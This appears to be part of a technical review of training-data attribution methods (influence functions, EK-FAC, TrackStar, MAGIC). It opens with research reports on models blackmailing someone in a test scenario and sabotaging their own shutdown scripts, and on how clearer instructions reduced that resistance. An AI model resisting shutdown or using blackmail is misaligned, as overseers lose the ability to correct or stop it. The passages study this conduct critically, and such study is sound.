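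Resampling can miss an idea's importance if the idea returns a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer returns. They applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, so these statements did not drive the decision. The threat to the model might still have driven it, even when the model wrote nothing about survival. Testing that requires changing the scenario.

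### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were solving a series of maths problems when a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since a model can't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. In 2025 they built a similar test and varied the instructions, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, a stricter standard than not sabotaging the shutdown.

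| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear priorities explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. Gemini's reasoning gives this some support, because 89% of the runs that failed despite the instruction to allow shutdown (16% of runs) included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

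Palisade's researchers agree that the models were largely trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed the models had a survival drive. But although their own clarified instructions reduced resistance, some models still resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found it less effective than their own wording.

The remaining dispute is about what the result means. Some critics argue that resisting shutdown to finish a task is itself the danger, because almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown. In their view, the priority instruction outweighs the model's reason to resist but does not remove it. Defenders of the ambiguity explanation answer that a motive is much less dangerous if one clear sentence can override it.

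The contrasts show that the instructions had a large effect. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for that model, test and wording is probably below 0.3%. Clearer priorities may not have produced the whole rise from 84% to 100%, because the new wording also told the model to keep requesting problems. It included this instruction because in some runs the model had tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing.

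The contrasts can't rule out a weak preference for survival, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge. They added the replacement warning only to the version with the priority instruction, so the warning could have shown an effect only if it made the model disobey an explicit command. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test. Another useful version would end the task early without shutting the model down. If models resisted that just as often, the threat of shutdown would not be needed to explain their resistance.

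## How do influence functions estimate the effect of a training example?

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without retraining the model. They start from the trained model and calculate how the output measure would change if that example had counted slightly more or less in training.

In a 1974 paper on the "influence curve", the statistician Frank Hampel described how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of extra data at any given value. More extreme values move the average further, but their effect on the median is limited. In 1977, R. Dennis Cook showed how to measure the effect of deleting one observation from a regression, and he and Sanford Weisberg expanded on this in their 1982 book *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. They worked with small datasets, including one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions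 via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning, where models have far more parameters.

### From a small weight to a score

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples and L(z, θ) the loss on example z, which for a language model is minus the log-probability of the text. The classical theory assumes that training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss,

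J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

The derivation has four steps:

1. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new parameters θ(ε) minimise J(θ) + εL(z, θ).
2. At a minimum every slope is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0, where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to the parameters.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of its second derivatives. Solving for the change in the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
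4. Apply the chain rule to the output measure φ(θ), which gives

dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

An example in the training set already has weight 1/n in J, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in the output measure is (1/n) × ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L.

The gradient ∇L gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters, which tends to be stronger for examples the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian adjusts that pull to account for the rest of the data. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small move would raise the loss on many other examples, so the parameters move little. Multiplying by ∇φ keeps only the part of the movement that affects the output.

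Koh and Liang use a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the Hessian matters. When they left the Hessian out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. When they included it, some of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

### Removing one number from an average

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each example z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The fitted value of θ is the average of the data, 4.

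The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so dθ/dε = 6. Removing the 10 corresponds to setting ε to −¼, which gives a predicted drop in the fitted value of 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Refitting on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, so the actual drop is 2.

The exact response to an extra weight ε in this case is

θ(ε) − 4 = 6ε / (1 + ε),

and the influence function leaves out the denominator. The 10 supplies a quarter of the curvature as well as a pull on the average. Without it, only three quarters of the resistance remains, and −1.5/0.75 = −2. With n numbers the prediction is too small by a factor of n/(n − 1), which hardly matters when n is a million. The error can still be large in a big dataset if one example supplies most of the curvature in some direction, as the only document on an obscure subject might. It also grows when several examples go at once. For removing both 3 and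 10, the influence function predicts a fall of 1.25, and the true fall is 2.5.

There is a second source of error when the output measure is a curved function of the parameter. For example, if the measure is half the squared error on a new data point, 5, its slope at θ = 4 is −1, so the predicted effect of removing the data point 10 is −1 × −1.5 = 1.5. Refitting without the 10 actually raises the measure from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4. Even with the correct parameter change of −2, a linear approximation would give an increase of only 2.

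The 10 therefore helps the model predict the 5, but papers differ on whether a helpful example gets a positive or negative score. Koh and Liang report the change in test loss per unit of added weight, which is −6 here, so their helpful examples are negative. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-probability of a response as the output measure, which makes helpful examples positive. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loss but drops the minus sign from the formula, so helpful examples are again positive. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives positive scores to examples whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction. Anyone comparing two sets of scores needs to check whether the output measure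 rises or falls as the model improves, and whether the score is for adding or removing the example.

The method works well for simple models. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also removed 20 of the 24 children from a set of data on diabetic patients, then trained a model on the rest to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

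### What breaks in a neural network

The derivation needs a loss with one lowest point and a model that has reached it. Neural networks usually fail on both counts.

Developers often stop training early, to save money or to avoid overfitting. Suppose that training on the four numbers stopped at 3.5 instead of 4. Removing the 3 and then training to the end gives 4.33, a rise of 0.83. But continuing to train on all four numbers would have produced 0.5 of that rise.

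A network can also have many equally good solutions. If we replace θ with the sum of two parameters, a + b, every pair that adds up to 4 fits equally well, so the loss is flat in the direction in which a rises and b falls by the same amount. A Hessian with a flat direction is singular, so H⁻¹ does not exist. Away from a minimum, the loss may also curve downward in some directions.

Researchers usually make two repairs. They replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix,

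G = average of JᵀH_yJ,

where J holds the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and H_y is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. This matrix treats the network as a straight-line function of its parameters, and with the usual losses it never has downward curvature. They then add damping, a positive number λ, to the curvature in every direction. The practical score is

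−∇φᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ),

where I is the identity matrix and θˢ are the parameters at which training stopped.

Damping changes the answer. With λ = 1 in the example of the four numbers, the predicted fall after removing the 10 shrinks from 1.5 to 0.75. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the damped formula estimates. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the θ that minimises

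(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Dᵢ penalises changes to the model's prediction on training example i. For a language model's usual loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. The last term penalises changes to the parameters. Both penalties are zero at θˢ, so θˢ is a true minimum when ε is zero, even if training stopped early. Setting ε to −1/n raises the loss on z while keeping the other predictions and all the parameters near their old values. This is closer to making a trained model forget z than to training a model without z.

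The formula gives the exact slope of the PBRF at ε = 0, but using that slope to predict the effect of a full removal is an approximation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore correctly describes the formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also correctly describes it as a first-order approximation.

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

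| Part of the mismatch | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training from scratch may reach a different solution from training that continues from θˢ |
| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters near θˢ |
| Non-convergence gap | Further training changes the model even if the data stay the same |
| Linearisation error | The formula extends a slope in a straight line |
| Solver error | The computer only approximates the inverse matrix |

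The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch on every task, including language modelling with a small two-layer transformer. The linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The next table shows how influence estimates for networks trained on handwritten digits correlated with three kinds of actual change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from θˢ | PBRF |
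|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from about 20 removals, so the numbers are rough. Deleting one image out of thousands also has a tiny effect, which the randomness of training can easily hide, and that alone would push the correlations in the first two columns towards zero. The match with the PBRF is much stronger but still uneven. LeNet's correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.52 when calculated on ranks, so the 0.93 probably comes mostly from a few large effects.

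Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small image network that had not finished training, but they retrained it from its existing parameters. Given the warm-start gap, the outcome is easier to predict than it would be after retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the quantity people had assumed, and that the estimates are still good enough to find mislabelled examples. But this difference is a serious limitation for claims about what the training data caused. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the PBRF captures the training process they wanted to understand, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model, such as the formation of a complex circuit. The PBRF also depends on λ, so teams that choose different values estimate different quantities. Grosse and colleagues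 set λ for each layer to a tenth of the average curvature.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. But we can compute the vector (G + λI)⁻¹∇φ without forming the whole inverse. We do this once for each output under study, then take the vector's dot product with the gradient of each training example.

Koh and Liang did this with repeated approximation. In a direction with curvature h between 0 and 2, their preferred algorithm, LiSSA, relies on the series

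1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

Each new term takes about as much computation as a gradient calculation. For h = 0.5, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and soon approaches the right answer, 2. For h = 0.001, the first 1,000 terms add up to only 63% of the right answer. The whole calculation has to start again for every new output.

Gradient similarity avoids the problem by ignoring curvature and scoring each example by the dot product of its gradient and the output's gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 10 and 0.1, and an output depends equally on both, with gradient (1, 1). Document A has gradient (3, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 1). The table omits the overall sign.

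| | Gradient similarity | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| Document B | 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.010 |

Document A has the larger gradient, but for a parameter that the rest of the data constrain tightly, so accounting for curvature reverses the ranking. Very heavy damping restores the original ranking because the damped formula approaches gradient similarity as λ grows, apart from a scaling factor. In every test that Grosse and colleagues ran, gradient similarity matched the PBRF less well than methods that include curvature.

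K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps much of the curvature at a manageable size. Take one layer that multiplies its input activations a by a matrix of weights. For a single token, the gradient of those weights is the product δaᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The layer's block of the Gauss–Newton matrix is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ, where ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

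G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of δδᵀ.

If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, its exact block has 10¹² entries, while A and S together have 2 million. Inverting the two small matrices gives the inverse of the large one.

K-FAC ignores curvature that involves two layers at once. It also assumes that activations and gradients are independent. If half the tokens had large activations and zero gradients, and the other half had zero activations and large gradients, the true curvature would be zero, but K-FAC would give a positive value.

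EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) reduces this second error. It takes the main directions of curvature from K-FAC and remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. This especially helps with language models, because the gradient of a passage is a sum over its tokens. K-FAC treats the tokens as independent, while the new measurement uses the gradient of the whole passage. However, for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, EK-FAC has to keep more than five times as many numbers in memory as the layer has weights.

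It's unclear how much the correction helps. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement in attribution from it and kept plain K-FAC, which they applied to compressed gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses EK-FAC as its reference because it predicted the results of retraining GPT-2 better than the other tested methods that can run on models with billions of parameters.

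EK-FAC made influence functions feasible for large language models. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) reports that researchers used Arnoldi iteration to apply them to image models with up to 300 million parameters in 2022, and that Grosse and colleagues reached language models with up to 52 billion a year later. On a language model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did. EK-FAC was also far faster when they studied several outputs, because they could fit the curvature once and reuse it for all of them.

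They calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and cut the scoring time by about a quarter. The paper describes that loss as acceptable, but it is large enough to change some rankings.

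Once the curvature problem was reduced, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Doing this for every document in the corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. The first kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and response, which can miss passages related only in meaning. The second compressed the processed gradients of many outputs and held them all in memory, so that each training gradient could be used for all of them before being discarded. In most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages this way, a fraction of the corpus.

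### Storing gradients for later use

The gradient of a training example does not depend on which output a researcher wants to explain, so a team could compute each gradient once and reuse it if there were room to store them all. A single gradient takes up 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. A common solution is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. The dot products of these lists approximate the dot products of the full gradients.

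Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used this in a method called TrackStar. It processes the gradients of training examples and of outputs in the same way:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all the parameters except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded. This stops a few unusually active parameters from dominating.
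3. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is an approximate Hessian for the projected gradients. Applying half of the inverse to each side has the same effect as putting the full inverse in the middle.
5. Divide by the length of the resulting list.

The score is the product of the two processed lists, which always lies between −1 and 1.

R is a weighted average of two matrices, one computed from the gradients of training examples and the other from the gradients of the test questions. The second matrix, which usually has a weight of 0.9 or more, reduces the effect of whatever the test questions share, such as the template "is located in the following country". As a result, a document's score for one question depends partly on which other questions are in the test.

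Dividing by gradient length has a larger effect on what the score means. Long documents often have large gradients and can reach the top of the ranking even when irrelevant. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* normalises its EK-FAC scores for a similar reason. A normalised score measures how closely the directions of two gradients match. It no longer predicts how much the output would change, and the sum of such scores does not predict the effect of removing a group of training examples.

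Chang and colleagues tested these corrections on a model with 8 billion parameters, using all 365 million documents in its training corpus. For each of about 5,400 factual questions, they found the ten highest-scoring documents, trained the finished model for one more step on each, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average rise was 0.04% with neither R nor the division by length, 1.95% with the division alone, and 2.11% with both.

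Most of the gain therefore comes from normalisation, the step that departs furthest from the original formula. In theory, removing the advantage of large gradients could have made the selected documents less effective, since a document with a large gradient moves the model more. Chang and colleagues suggest that normalisation removes noise. The test measures the effect of one extra training step at the end of training, which is a different estimand from both removal and the PBRF.

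Heo and colleagues compress gradients much further. They keep the main directions of curvature from EK-FAC and find the combinations of those directions along which the training gradients vary most. They then store only the sign of each gradient's component along each combination, plus one scale per layer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this shrinks a gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. Processing an example takes about a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 chip, so a million examples would take almost three days.

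On GPT-2, the compressed gradients predicted the results of retraining better than those from rival methods that used 16 times as much storage. For the larger models, Heo and colleagues checked only whether the compressed scores reproduced the ranking from EK-FAC. They defend this check with results from GPT-2, where versions that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also predicted retraining better. It is an open question whether this holds for a model hundreds of times larger, and agreement with EK-FAC can't reveal errors in EK-FAC itself.

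### Sampling nearby models instead of inverting a matrix

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They replace the single trained model with a cloud of models around it. A model with parameters w appears in the cloud with probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ βᵢLᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − θˢ‖²),

where Lᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, βᵢ is the weight of that example (normally 1), and γ keeps the cloud close to the trained parameters θˢ.

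The Bayesian influence function is the rate at which the average of φ over the cloud changes as βᵢ changes. Raising βᵢ makes models that do badly on example i rarer. If those models also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. The exact relation is

d(average of φ)/dβᵢ = −Cov(Lᵢ, φ),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with γ = 0, the cloud is a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance ¼. The covariance between the loss on the 10 and w is −6 × ¼ = −1.5. Removing the 10 lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the average is −1.5, as before. The two methods differ when the output measure is curved. For the loss on the new data point 5, the Bayesian version predicts a rise of 1.53 instead of 1.5, because the covariance accounts for some of the curvature. The true rise is still about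 4. Both methods assume that the output changes linearly with the example's weight, and sampling does not remove the error this causes.

Kreer and colleagues sample the cloud by taking small training steps from the trained parameters, adding random noise to each step, and pulling the parameters back towards their starting point. At each sampled model, they record the loss on every training example and every output under study, then use these losses to compute the covariances. The method needs no special formula for each type of layer, so it can include attention. It can also score every pair of individual tokens in the same run.

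On a small image classifier, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took about five times as long to compute. They did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. The Bayesian method is faster than EK-FAC for large models when there are few examples to score. With 400 training passages and 18 outputs, it was about 100 times faster on the largest language models tested. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain those models, so accuracy at that size is unknown. As with damping, the result depends on settings such as γ, and there is little theory to guide the choice.

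| Method | What it has to store | Main computation | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | Curvature matrices, often several times the size of the layers | One fit per model, then one gradient per passage for each batch of outputs | 52 billion parameters |
| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) | 87 TB for 365 million documents | One gradient per document, reusable | 8 billion |
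| One-bit projection (Heo and colleagues) | About 116 KB per example at the largest size, plus shared matrices | One EK-FAC fit, then one gradient per example, reusable | 32 billion |
| Bayesian influence (Kreer and colleagues) | One loss per example for each sampled model | One forward pass per example for each sampled model | 2.8 billion in the published examples |

Model size alone is a poor guide to what each method can do. The 2023 result for a 52-billion-parameter model covers only the MLP layers and part of the corpus, while TrackStar searched the whole corpus of a smaller model. Heo and colleagues worked with fine-tuning examples, which are far fewer than pretraining documents. The Bayesian method would need a great deal of compute for a whole corpus, because each of its 2,000 sampled models must run a forward pass over every document. A gradient takes about as much compute as three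 forward passes, so the Bayesian method would need several hundred times as much compute as one gradient per document.

None of these teams checked its scores by retraining a model with a billion or more parameters. At that scale, they tested the scores with a single extra training step or by measuring agreement with EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the PBRF only on models of up to 810 million parameters. Another family of methods doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. These methods differentiate through the training steps, which takes much more computation per output.

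## How accurately can the effect of removing training data be predicted?

A training example's attribution score should predict the effect of removing that example. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests this by removing random sets of examples many times, retraining the model each time, and comparing the order of the predicted results with the order of the actual results.

Most methods predict the output measure after removal by taking its value for the model trained on all the data and subtracting the scores of the removed examples. They differ in how they calculate the scores.

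### Regression, averages and cheap approximations

A datamodel is a linear formula fitted to the results of many retrainings, usually on random halves of the data. An example's datamodel score is therefore its average effect when about half of the other examples are missing. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, instead scores each example by its Shapley value. Both methods require training far too many models to be practical for a large language model.

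Gradient methods are cheaper. TRAK replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and computes influence in this simpler model. To reduce noise, it averages over several trained models. TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. As *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines it, the score of training example z for test example z′ is

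Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z′, θₖ),

where θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint k and ηₖ is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. Each term estimates how much one step on z would lower the loss on z′. TracIn ignores what later training does to that improvement. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, accounts for later training approximately, by dividing the run into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as stable within each.

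In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on GPT-2 by retraining it on random halves of a set of Wikipedia articles. LoRIF and LoGRA both store compressed gradients, but LoRIF saves each one as a product of two thin matrices, which takes less storage and so allows a less severe projection.

| Method | LDS | Time to score 487 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |
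| LoRIF | 0.34 | 4.8 minutes |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 3.5 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 4.0 minutes |
| Gradient dot products at the end of training | 0.06 | 3.5 minutes |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

The times don't include preparing the stored gradients. Even the best correlation here, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the rankings.

### Taking the gradient back through every training step

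MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the slope exactly for one training run. It treats training as a chain of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Each state contains the model's parameters and anything else the optimizer (the rule for updating them) keeps in memory. The popular optimizer Adam, for example, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. Each update has the form

s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, g_t), where g_t = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, s_t).

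The sum covers the examples in batch t, and wᵢ is the weight of example i. Changing wᵢ alters every update that uses the example, and each altered update changes the starting point for all later ones. MAGIC follows these effects backward:

1. Compute Δ_T, the slope of the output measure with respect to the final state.
2. Go back one step, and reload the state and batch from that step.
3. For each example in the batch, calculate how much a small change in its weight would change the final output through this update. Add the result to the example's score.
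4. Calculate Δ_t, the slope of the final output with respect to the state before this update.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is also the output measure. It starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the current example. Training on 4 and then on 10 takes θ from 0 to 2 and then to 6. The last step moved θ by 4, so the example 10 gets a score of 4. The example 4 moved θ by 2, but the last step halved the effect of that move, so its score is 1. A method that ignores later training, such as TracIn, would give it a score of 2.

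The forecasts are then 5 without the example 4 and 2 without the example 10, and both are correct. With both examples removed, the forecast is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, but the true result is 0. The scores are exact slopes, but adding them leaves out the interaction between the two examples.

Storing every state of a long training run would take too much memory. For a run of T steps, MAGIC keeps about log T states and recomputes the rest, which brings the total to roughly T + T log T training steps. In practice, scoring one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. With the same computation, a researcher could retrain the model after three to five different removals and measure every output of interest each time. MAGIC is the better choice when there is one output and many possible removals.

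The slope must also be stable when the weights change slightly, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Adam divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. Adding a small constant under the root fixes this, but the developer must do this before training. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest starting the calculation from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but then the data from those steps receive no scores.

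### Nearly perfect forecasts for small removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, the LDS was 0.96, while the earlier methods they tested reached about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, updating only a small set of added weights. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 for the loss on exam questions, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted roughly the right size of effect, while predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude. The LDS does not measure this kind of error.

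Accuracy fell as the removals grew towards 20% of the data. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that MAGIC's LDS on the same kind of image classifier was 0.91 for 1% removals and 0.78 for 5%. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 for both removal sizes. Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, which probably keeps the effects of the data closer to linear.

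These removals are random, so when several documents state the same fact, they rarely take out all of them. If either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, a random 1% removal takes out both only about once in 10,000 tries. A method could therefore score 0.97 and still fail to predict the effect of removing every copy of a fact.

### Scoring many outputs at once

Scoring outputs separately takes one backward pass through training for each, so 500 outputs need 500 passes. But one pass can score any weighted sum of outputs, because the slope of that sum is the same weighted sum of the individual slopes. Chen and colleagues use this to estimate the scores for all the outputs from fewer passes, each paired with an additional forward calculation.

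Two algorithms choose the weighted sums. MAGE is designed to reproduce MAGIC's scores as closely as possible, and SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS. The table shows the results for 500 outputs and removals of 1% of the training data.

| | Backward passes | LDS, image classifier | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

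SPELL gets about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the passes. If only a few of the outputs matter, it would be better to run MAGIC on those.

For the image classifier, MAGE reproduced MAGIC's scores with 16% error and SPELL with 78%, yet SPELL predicted the results of retraining better. The error measure gives most weight to outputs with large scores, while the LDS, which measures how well scores predict retraining, counts all outputs equally. Comparing a method's scores with more exact ones is therefore an unreliable substitute for testing them by retraining.

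### Where the forecasts go wrong

In the standard leave-one-out effect, an example disappears from the whole of training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study a narrower change, which removes the example from the one step that used it and keeps the rest of the run the same. With plain gradient descent, the predicted effect on the loss L(z′) is

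η_s ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ [∏ (I − η_t H_t)] ∇L(z, θ_s),

where s is the step that used the example z, and the product runs over all later steps. H_t is the Hessian of the loss on batch t. Each factor in the product shows how one later step shrinks, stretches or turns the original change. In the example with one parameter, the only later factor was ½.

This score depends on when the model saw the example. An early document about quantum computing will matter less if many similar ones follow it. Classical influence functions use only the finished model, so they give two identical documents the same score wherever they appeared in training. Wang and colleagues estimated average influence throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model. It was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long time, and rose again towards the end.

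In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked scores of this kind by removing examples from single training steps and rerunning the rest of training. Earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the earlier ones by how well each formula's scores rank-correlated with the true effects.

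| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helps in every row, but large errors remain at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation. Larger steps take the model further from the point where the slope was measured, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. On small image networks, the formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate they tried when few training steps remained. Some of the error may also come from the Hessian approximation in the earlier method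 they adapted.

Wang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the error does not have to grow as training gets longer. Their proof requires a lower maximum learning rate for longer runs, so it does not contradict these results.

Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. MAGIC avoids the optimizer mismatch because it differentiates the actual updates, but its forecasts are still linear extrapolations.

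### One run, the average run or all possible runs

Let f be the output measure after one retraining and E[f] its average over many retrainings with different random choices. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a forecast f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

Better attribution can reduce only the error in predicting the average result across runs. Suppose that the log-probability of an answer after a removal averages −1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. A forecast of −1.0 has an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. A perfect forecast of the average would still have an expected squared error of 0.09, because results vary between runs.

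MAGIC removes the second part by holding the random choices fixed. It can therefore be used to tell whether a document affected one particular model, such as the one a company is selling. A developer choosing data for the next model instead needs the average effect over many possible runs. Averaging MAGIC's scores over many random starts would give that, but the full computation would have to be repeated for each start. The effect in any one run can't be recovered from an average.

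Some of MAGIC's advantage in the 1% tests arises because TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict average behaviour across training runs, while the tests measured how well each method predicted specific runs.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue for predicting the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. Suppose that with a certain document in the data, every run gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. Without it, half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1. Removing the document doesn't change the average, so it would seem unimportant under the LDS, which in this setting tests forecasts of averages. But removing it makes the probability of the right answer vary widely from run to run.

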